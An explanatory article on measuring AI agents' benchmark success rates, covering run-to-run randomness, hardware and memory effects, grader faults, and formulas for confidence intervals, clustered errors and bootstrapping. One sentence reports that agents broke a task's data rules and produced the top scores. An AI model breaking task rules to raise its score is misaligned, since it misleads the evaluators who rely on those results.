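# Measuring AI agents' success rates: confidence intervals, leaked benchmarks and task difficulty

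## What does an AI agent's success rate measure?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running commands or filling in web forms. An agent works step by step until it finishes a job or reaches a limit, while a simple chatbot answers and stops. Developers and buyers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The usual headline result is the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes. An agent that completes 58 of 100 tasks scores 58%.

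An agent's success rate is its score on a particular set of tasks, much like an exam mark. If the agent attempts the same 100 tasks again, it will usually complete a different number of them. The tasks also nearly always represent a much larger body of work that nobody has tested the agent on.

### One task from start to finish

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, includes a small coding example. The agent has to fix a program's login check, which lets people in when the password field is empty.

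The *task* consists of the written instruction, a starting environment (here a copy of the program's code with the fault still in it) and a rule for success. In a simple version of the example, the rule is a pair of automatic tests. One tries to log in with an empty password and the other with no password value, and the program must refuse both. The *grader* applies the rule. Here it is the software that runs the two tests, but for other tasks it may be another language model or a person.

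A language model takes in text and produces text. It can write a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file, but other software has to carry out the request. This software, called the *scaffold*, gives the model a list of tools, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and stops the process after a set number of steps. The agent is the model and the scaffold together. These terms vary, and many developers call the scaffold a "harness". Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory management that shape the model's behaviour. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that hands out the tasks and collects the grades.

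A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one task (Anthropic's word is "trial"), and a *full run* is one attempt at every task in the benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a run as a loop. At each step the model receives the whole record so far and writes a response, which may include a tool request. The environment returns a result, and the scaffold adds the response and the result to the record. In the login task the agent might list the files that deal with passwords, read one, edit it, run the program's own tests and stop. The grader then checks the agent's work. Many current tasks are far longer. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge and Jibbscript, 2026) describes tasks that each contain a whole software project and take tens or hundreds of tool requests.

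A good grader checks the final state of the environment rather than the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent finishes with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Graders can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that in a simulated booking task, its model Opus 4.5 used a loophole in an airline's policy to get the customer a better result than the task's writers had planned for, and the grader counted this as a failure. A success rate therefore measures how often an agent passes a particular grader, and how closely that matches doing the job well depends on how carefully the grader was written.

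### Why two runs end differently

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always picks that token. The random draws start from a number called a *seed*, and using the same seed reproduces the same draws. This sampling seed affects one run of the model. A training seed starts the random processes used to make the model, such as ordering the training examples, so changing it produces a different model.

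Setting the temperature to 0 does not make runs identical. Bjarnason and colleagues explain that the software serving a model splits its arithmetic across parallel hardware and processes requests in batches, so rounding can differ slightly between runs. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The environment also varies, since a tool may respond faster in one run than in another, or time out.

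Small differences then grow, because every later step depends on the record of the earlier ones. Suppose two runs at the login task differ at first only in the name of the file the agent opens. In one run, the agent opens the code for the login page, adds a check there for an empty password, sees the fault disappear and stops. A request with no password value still gets through, so the run fails. In the other run, the agent opens the shared function that verifies all passwords, repairs it and passes both tests.

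If an agent's outcomes vary between runs, it is more accurate to say that it has some chance of fixing the login fault than that it can or cannot fix it. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* criticises the common practice of treating language models as deterministic functions, which always give the same output for the same input. Under that assumption, one run would be enough to show whether the agent can fix the fault.

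### From single runs to a success rate

That chance is the *task success probability*, the probability that a given agent succeeds at a given task in one run. Evaluators can't observe it directly, because a run yields only a pass or a fail, so they estimate it from repeated runs. For example, 7 passes in 10 runs at the login task give an estimate of 0.7. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) formalizes this for language models by assigning a pass probability to each pair of model and test item. The number of passes in repeated runs then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Under that model, the order of passes and failures adds no information about the probability beyond the count of passes. The model requires independent runs, so it would not apply to an agent that kept notes from one run and used them in the next.

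The *success rate* is an agent's probability of solving a task, averaged over the tasks. It is also called pass@1, the chance of solving a task in a single attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that most researchers estimate it from one full run and report the fraction of tasks that passed. This estimate is legitimate but rough, and it can differ from the *true* success rate, which is the figure that an unlimited number of runs would approach.

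An agent's success rate measures its model and scaffold together. Some models work unusually well with some scaffolds. As Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, a company choosing a complete system to install wants the score to reflect that advantage, but it is a source of error for a researcher ranking the underlying models.

An invented benchmark makes these quantities concrete. It has 100 tasks at three levels of difficulty, and one agent has the following chances of success:

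| Tasks | Number | Task success probability | Expected passes in one full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Medium | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Hard | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 0.58 on average | 58 |

The agent's true success rate is 58%. In a real evaluation, the evaluator would have only the passes and failures. In this example we also know the probabilities, so we can check how far an estimate is from the true rate.

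### These tasks, or tasks like these?

A sentence such as "the agent succeeds 58% of the time" can be a claim about exactly these 100 tasks or about the wider class of tasks that the benchmark stands for. The quantity to estimate is the *fixed-benchmark target* in the first case and the *task-population target* in the second. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

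A developer who wants to know whether yesterday's change to the scaffold broke anything can rerun a fixed set of tasks and look only at those results. Someone deciding whether to have an agent fix next month's software faults cares about tasks that are not in the benchmark. Published scores are usually for the second kind of reader, but reports often omit whether a score is meant to describe the fixed set or the wider class of tasks. The choice can change a conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions but not on the wider class.

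With enough runs, an evaluator can measure an agent's success rate on a fixed benchmark as precisely as they want, but more runs can't do the same for its success rate on the wider class of tasks. Suppose that class is 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard tasks, so that the agent's success rate on the whole class is also 58%. A team that draws 100 tasks at random from the class will rarely get exactly that mix. If it draws 36 easy, 40 medium and 24 hard tasks, the agent's true success rate on the resulting benchmark is 54.8%. Even after a million full runs, the team's estimate would settle near 54.8%, and it would need new tasks from the class to better estimate the 58%.

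Language researchers encountered this problem decades ago. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. An experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests people on them and finds a statistically significant difference in favour of the nouns. A second experimenter picks other words and finds a significant difference in favour of the verbs. Both may be right about the words they used, but it would be a mistake to generalise to all nouns and verbs as if the choice of words made no difference. Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Testing more people on the same words would make each experimenter more confident without correcting it.

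Benchmark builders rarely draw tasks at random from a list of all possible tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, acknowledges this and calls the larger population of tasks hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Hardy and colleagues define it more precisely, treating tasks as draws from a benchmark's own process of construction and grading. The population is then roughly the further tasks that the same builders would have produced in the same way, which is narrower than "software engineering" or "office work". SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from popular Python projects, and no statistical formula can convert a score on it into a success rate on a bank's private code in another programming language.

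### Putting a size on the uncertainty

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean, and two kinds matter here. *Run variance* is the variance in outcome across runs of the same agent on the same task. For a task with success probability p, it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the medium tasks and 0.09 for the easy and hard ones, whose outcomes are more predictable. Its average over the 100 tasks is 0.154. *Task variance* is the variance in success probability across tasks, which is about 0.090 in the example.

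An agent can reach 58% in different ways. One that always solves the same 58 tasks and always fails the other 42 has only task variance, while one with a 0.58 chance at every task has only run variance. An evaluator could not distinguish either from the agent in the table after a single full run, because all three would pass about 58 tasks, but repeated runs would quickly show the difference.

The *standard error* expresses the uncertainty in the units of the score. It is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, due to chance. When an agent has made one run at each of n independently drawn tasks and the observed success rate is s, the standard error of that proportion is

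$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For s = 0.58 and n = 100, the formula gives a standard error of 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. It includes both run variance and task variance, so it suits the task-population target. It is too large for the fixed-benchmark target, where the tasks are fixed and only run variance counts; the standard error there is 3.9 points. Unlimited runs of each task would shrink that error to zero, but would reduce the task-population error only from 4.9 to 3.0 points. Halving the 3.0 would take 400 tasks instead of 100.

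A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the standard error. If the evaluation were repeated many times, a stated share of the intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true value. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. For an agent that succeeds on 58% of 100 tasks, the interval for its success rate across the task population is roughly 48% to 68%.

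The 58% success rate can mislead readers in three ways. First, even if the agent and tasks stay the same, about one full run in four will score below 54% or above 62% by chance. Second, leaked answers can raise the score without any gain in skill. If the model had memorised working solutions to the 20 hard tasks, the agent's true success rate on this benchmark would be 76%. Third, the benchmark's mix of difficulty may not match the work it is meant to represent. If it had 20 easy and 40 hard tasks instead of 40 easy and 20 hard, the same agent's true success rate would be 42%.

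## How much does a score change with the run, the machine and the grader?

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same agents repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified to measure how much a success rate varies when the agent and the tasks stay the same. In each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, an agent tries to resolve a reported problem in a real Python project, and automatic tests check whether it succeeded.

The team combined three models with two scaffolds. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for use in coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. The first scaffold, nano-agent, is the team's own minimal one, so none of the models can have been trained with it. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train their model. The team tested each of the six agents at two temperatures, 0 and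 the one its developers recommend. They ran each of these twelve set-ups through the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 task attempts.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
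| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Each percentage is the mean score over ten full runs. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run's score from that mean.

The best and worst full runs of each set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A developer who ran it once before and once after a scaffold change that had no effect could have reported a five-point gain.

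Run variance alone would produce differences of about this size. The invented agent from the previous section has an average run variance of 0.154. On 500 tasks with the same mix of difficulty, its full-run scores would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the measured standard deviations range from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The standard deviation is a better summary than the gap between the best and worst scores, because that gap grows with the number of runs. For ten draws from a normal distribution, the gap averages about three standard deviations.

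Other studies find the same thing on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six agents, made from three scaffolds and two models, 52 times each. The highest and lowest of the six agents' average scores differed by 0.0095, which is less than the standard deviation of a typical agent's own runs, 0.0107. These figures exclude ten runs that broke the task's data rules, seven of which had the highest scores in the study. Retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents did.

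Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn by trial and error, had already faced this problem. Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that variation between training runs made reported improvements hard to interpret. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues found that comparisons based on a few runs were unreliable, and that researchers had cut the number of runs as benchmarks came to require more computation. Interval estimates then became the recommended practice. Each of those runs trained a network from a different random seed, whereas repeated runs of an agent all use one finished model. But the computation required discourages repeated runs in both cases. The 60,000 coding runs used more than 25 billion tokens.

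### Why temperature 0 does not help

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores steadier for any of the six agents in the 60,000-run study, and it raised the standard deviation for four of them. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other.

The variation starts with rounding in the model's arithmetic. Many models compute in BF16, a number format that keeps only about two or three significant digits, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1, each small number is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1.

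Identical requests can produce different outputs mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size with it, according to a passage from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that Willison (2025) quotes. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, the software chooses its order of addition according to the shape of the computation, so other users' requests in the same batch can change the last digits of a model's probabilities and change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also shows that a popular explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of the additions, is incomplete, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives results that match to the last bit.

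Yuan and colleagues tested four small models on mathematics and coding questions at temperature 0, using twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9 points across the twelve combinations. On the 500 problems of MATH500 it was only 1 point, as expected from a larger test. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviations fell to zero and 0.1 points. Evaluators can therefore get close to exact repeatability if they run the model on their own machines and accept slower runs and higher memory use, but they usually can't if they rent the model through a company's service.

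An agent's results also vary for reasons outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list the retrieved documents and memory that go into the prompt, the rules for retries and timeouts, and the responses of live tools. Even with a fixed seed, a web page can change or a request can time out.

### From one phrase to opposite outcomes

In the 60,000-run study, pairs of runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0, a delay of a sentence or two in runs of thousands of tokens.

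Bjarnason and colleagues examine one pair of runs in detail. The task comes from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Django's `Paginator` class divides a long list into pages, and the agent has to add a method that lets programmers loop over those pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted the task twice with nano-agent at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

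In the first run, the agent then guessed the file's name and searched only that file. In the second, it searched the whole directory and saw more of the surrounding code. It found the right file both times. The first run failed because the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. In the second run, it found the correct place and passed.

One pair of runs can't prove that the phrase decided the result, because the runs could also have diverged at many later points. Testing that would require restarting the agent many times from just after each phrase and comparing the success rates. Still, the example shows a limit of exact repeatability. A perfectly deterministic agent would pass this task every time or fail it every time, so the evaluator would not learn that a trivial change in wording might have reversed the result.

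### Which tasks are unstable?

An agent's scores vary more on some tasks than on others. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam five times each. The benchmark uses long professional tasks and gives partial credit, so the researchers sorted the scores into three categories, pass, partial and fail. All five runs fell in the same category on 65 tasks but not on the other 22. The median standard deviation across a task's runs was 0.007 for all 87 tasks, where 1 is full marks, and 0.350 for the 22 tasks with mixed results.

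The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, condenses this into one number. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between tasks}}{\text{variance between tasks} + \text{variance between runs of the same task}}$$

For Sonnet, the variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so the ICC was 0.143 / 0.183 = 0.78. This means about 78% of the variation in individual scores came from differences between tasks, and 22% from differences between runs.

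For the invented agent, the task variance is 0.090 and the run variance is 0.154, which gives an ICC of 0.37. The agent is much less consistent than Sonnet because it has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 of its 100 tasks. Its ICC would be 1 if it always solved the same 58 tasks, and 0 if it had a 58% chance of solving each task.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure from psychology and medicine, to evaluate agents. By the conventions they adopt from clinical measurement, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is good. They ran two models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. On the hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6% of questions correctly with an ICC of 0.304, so its few successes mostly did not repeat. GPT-5 answered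 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.629.

They also argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too, which seems wrong. If an upgrade gave the agent that always solves the same 58 tasks an even chance at each of the other 42, its success rate would rise from 58% to 79%, a large and real improvement, but its ICC would fall from 1 to 0.37. The ICC also depends on the benchmark. If all the tasks are about equally hard for an agent, its success rate varies little between them, and the ICC will be low however the agent behaves. The ICC describes how an agent arrived at its score, but it is a poor test of whether the score improved.

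Estimates of instability also vary between experiments. Sediqin and colleagues repeated the Sonnet experiment on 50 of the 87 tasks with the same settings. This time 23 tasks (46%) changed band, compared with the 13 or so expected from the first experiment's rate of 25%. Five runs per task is a small sample, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so conditions may also have changed between the two experiments. When four other agents attempted the same 50 tasks, between 18% and 28% of tasks changed band, depending on the agent.

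The pattern held on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Sediqin and colleagues used public leaderboard runs from five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Depending on the agent, between 27% and 42% of tasks had at least one pass and one failure in five runs.

### How much memory did the agent have?

The computer an agent works on can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of that benchmark, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because the agent's working environment had crashed. Terminal-Bench recommends how much memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's system shut down an environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended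 amount, while the leaderboard's host let environments exceed it briefly.

The company then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, which is often more than the gap between the top agents on a leaderboard.

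Crashes explain only part of this. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut the crash rate from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. When the limit was removed, the crash rate fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4, because agents could now use solutions that the limit had ruled out.

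One task, for example, requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing large standard data-science packages. This works with generous memory, but with tight memory the environment crashes before the agent writes any code of its own. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs very little memory. The approach that the task favours therefore depends on the memory limit, which makes the limit part of the task.

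The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased the success rate by 1.54 percentage points, over 227 tasks with ten runs each. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model service responds more slowly when busy, though it did not measure this. The company advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match. The Terminal-Bench maintainers have since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with ample spare resources and then chose limits that did not affect the results.

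### Runs that nobody graded

A grader can go wrong without producing an error message. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes a case on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard that tests agents with shared software. HAL had tested nine models on TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings for a customer simulated by another language model. Each model was run with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which was written for this benchmark, and Generalist, which is meant for any kind of task. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, Generalist scored 30%, which was 13 points behind Tool-Calling and made the general-purpose scaffold look much less accurate.

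The gap came from the way conversations ended. TAU-bench grades a run only when the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often finished its work, sent a closing message and exited. The customer usually did not reply with the signal, so the grader never compared the database with the correct result, and the software recorded a zero. The grader checked 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

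Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded runs. Generalist's success rate rose to 43%, level with Tool-Calling, whose score barely changed. About 49% of Generalist's runs had automatically been scored zero, and roughly 27% of those should have passed. Correcting them adds about 13 percentage points (0.49 × 0.27 ≈ 0.13), which accounts for the whole gap between the two agents.

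After the correction, Generalist still trailed Tool-Calling with seven of the nine models, though often by margins too small to mean much on one or two runs of 41 tasks. Most of the recovered passes came from tasks where the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent could pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, Generalist's rate rose only from 28% to 33%. But this lenient rule had always applied to Tool-Calling too. HAL's maintainers reproduced the fault and now label the Generalist scores as a lower bound, but the published numbers haven't changed.

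Liu also examined τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench, whose software can regrade old runs under new rules. The software identified one kind of test by a particular agent's name. Four files used a closely related name, so the software rebuilt their environments without some of the tools the agents had used. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the software still printed them as ordinary results. Even a correct, announced change to the grading of τ²-bench's banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

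Graders also sometimes pass work that should fail. When Sediqin and colleagues reran Terminal-Bench's graders on saved work, 16 of 172 recorded passes became failures, and no recorded failures became passes.

Sometimes the tasks themselves are flawed. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, such as instructions that were too specific or tests that were too loose, and OpenAI has reported flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified. Repairing the Terminal-Bench tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order, because the defects had affected all the agents in much the same way. HAL's fault affected only one of the two scaffolds, so it created a false ranking.

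### What repetition can and can't fix

Differences between runs are *random variation*. They push the score up in one full run and down in the next, so they shrink in an average. An ungraded half of the runs is a *systematic error*, which pushes the score the same way every time. If *b* is the systematic error, σ the standard deviation of a single full run's score and *m* the number of full runs, the typical error of the average is

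$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}}$$

Averaging more full runs (a larger *m*) reduces the random error but not the bias, *b*. Suppose that, because of a fault, each of the invented agent's task attempts has a 10% chance of going ungraded and being recorded as a failure. The agent's true success rate on the benchmark is 58%, but its recorded scores will centre on 52.2%, so *b* is 5.8 percentage points. The standard deviation of the score from one full run is about 4.2 points, so the typical error is 7.2 points after one full run, 6.0 after ten and 5.8 after a hundred.

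Repeating the runs can even mislead the reader more. After ten full runs, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate on these tasks would extend from about 50% to 55%, which looks precise but excludes the true value.

Whether a cause of error is random or systematic depends on what changes between repeats. A server that slows down at busy times adds random variation if the evaluator spreads the runs over several days, but a systematic error if they all happen on Monday morning. A fixed memory limit affects every full run in the same way, so averaging will not reveal it.

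Evaluators find systematic errors by changing or checking one part of the set-up at a time. Anthropic varied the memory and kept everything else fixed. Liu worked entirely from published records. He recommends that leaderboards show each score alongside the share of runs that reached the grader. Generalist's entry would have read "30% success, 51% graded".

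## How is a confidence interval for one agent's success rate calculated?

A confidence interval reflects only random variation, so an evaluator has to deal with faults such as ungraded runs before calculating one. The calculation has to combine the variance between runs of the same task with the variance between tasks.

### Tasks and runs in one formula

Suppose an evaluator draws *M* tasks independently from a wider class and runs the agent *N* times on each. The agent's score is the share of runs it passes on each task, averaged over the *M* tasks.

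At one particular task with success probability p, a single run has variance p(1 − p), and averaging *N* independent runs divides this by *N*. The evaluator could also have drawn a different task with a different p. By the law of total variance, the two contributions add up. The share of passes at a randomly drawn task therefore has variance τ² + v/N, where τ² is the task variance and *v* is the average run variance. Averaging over *M* independent tasks divides the total by *M*:

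$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\tau^2 + v/N}{M}$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Miller gives the formula for language models in general, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive it for agents in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. For the fixed-benchmark target, the tasks can't change, so the τ² term drops out and the variance is v/(NM).

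In the invented 100-task benchmark, τ² is 0.0896 and *v* is 0.154. With five runs per task, the variance for the task population is (0.0896 + 0.154/5)/100 = 0.0012, and the standard error is 3.5 percentage points.

| Runs per task | Standard error, task population | Standard error, fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 2 | 4.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
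| 20 | 3.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Unlimited | 3.0 points | 0 |

Running each task five times instead of once halves the variance for the task population, and further runs reduce it only a little. Miller considers a similar case in which the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second run per question cuts the variance by a third, six runs cut it by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding new tasks can reduce the variance past that limit. If the evaluator used the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 points instead of 3.5.

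Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to remove run variance. On a set of true/false questions, for example, the model's chance of a correct answer might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. The run variance disappears, but the task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, but the evaluator can no longer reduce any of it by repeating the runs.

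### Estimating the two standard errors from data

In a real evaluation nobody knows τ² or *v*, but the evaluator doesn't need them separately for the task population. If ŝᵢ is the share of runs that passed at task *i* and s is the overall score, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{population}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\hat{s}_i - s)^2}$$

This is the ordinary standard error of an average, calculated from one number per task, the observed share of successful runs. The spread of those shares already includes both kinds of variance, because run variance makes them differ more across tasks than the true probabilities do.

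For the fixed benchmark, the evaluator adds up the run variance estimated at each task:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{fixed}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\hat{s}_i(1-\hat{s}_i)}{N-1}}$$

The divisor is N − 1 rather than N because a few runs tend to understate the variance. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of success on a task will sometimes succeed in five runs out of five, and those runs will show no variation.

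With one run per task, this second formula divides by zero, and a better formula would not solve the problem. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves that an interval valid for every possible fixed set of tasks has to stay wide after one run per task, even when the score is exactly right. The proof compares sets of tasks where repeated runs of a task always give the same result with sets where about half the runs of every task succeed. One run per task can produce the same results on both, so the interval has to allow for both. An evaluator with a single full run should therefore use the larger figure, 4.9 points in the example, for either target. For the fixed benchmark, this figure is larger than necessary, but on average it is never too small.

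### Why 500 runs are not 500 tasks

Five runs at each of 100 tasks produce 500 passes and failures, but putting n = 500 into the simple formula from the first section, √(s(1 − s)/n), gives the wrong standard error. The formula would be correct for 500 independently drawn tasks. Here it gives 2.2 points, which is too small for the task population (the correct figure is 3.5) and too large for the fixed benchmark (1.8). A "95%" interval for the task population calculated from the 2.2-point standard error would contain the true rate only about 79% of the time.

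The mistake gets worse with more runs and fewer tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.4825. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, while grouping them by task gave 0.073, nearly three times as much. The first standard error gives an interval of 43% to 53%, and the second gives 34% to 63%. In a set-up like this, the narrower interval would miss the true population rate nearly half the time. When they raised the number of runs per task to 100, the incorrect standard error kept shrinking as if they had tested new tasks.

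They tested a version of the Qwen model on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks, in five areas with about 100 tasks each and at least 20 runs per task. The standard errors for its success rates were still 3.0 to 4.1 percentage points. After that many runs, nearly all of the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks.

### When tasks come in families

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent draws, but in many benchmarks they are not. For example, several coding tasks may come from the same software project, and an agent that misunderstands the project's structure can fail them all. Those tasks then provide less information about the agent's success rate than the same number of unrelated tasks.

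Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, a technique from the social sciences. It adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same group, or cluster:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\, d_j}$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is a task's score minus the overall score. The sum covers every pair of tasks *i* and *j* that share a cluster. If two tasks in a cluster both score above average, or both below, the product of their *d* values is positive and increases the standard error. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

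Suppose the 100 invented tasks came from 20 software projects, five from each, and the agent attempted each task once. If results within a project were uncorrelated, the standard error would be 4.9 points, as before. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be 6.6 points. If the agent always passed or failed all five tasks in a project together, the benchmark would effectively contain only 20 independent observations, and the standard error would be 11 points.

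Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three question-answering benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. The clustered error was about three times as large, so the benchmark held about as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test. An evaluator therefore can't judge how much clusters matter just from knowing that a benchmark has them.

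Repeated runs of the same task also form a cluster. If an evaluator enters all 500 runs of the invented agent and marks each task as a cluster, the formula gives the correct 3.5 points instead of the incorrect 2.2. When tasks also come in families, each family should be a cluster, so that its tasks and their runs stay together.

### Resampling whole tasks

The *bootstrap* replaces the formula with simulation. The evaluator treats the tasks in the benchmark as a stand-in for the wider class and repeatedly draws new benchmarks from them:

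1. Draw *M* tasks at random from the *M* tasks in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all *N* runs of every task drawn, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the scores. The range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles is a 95% interval.

The job-search company Indeed compared this procedure with four alternatives in July 2026. It simulated a model that sorts items into four categories with a true accuracy of 70%, then counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true accuracy over 2,000 simulated evaluations. With 200 items and five runs per item, the intervals from resampling whole items contained it 95.2% of the time and were 5.9 points wide on average.

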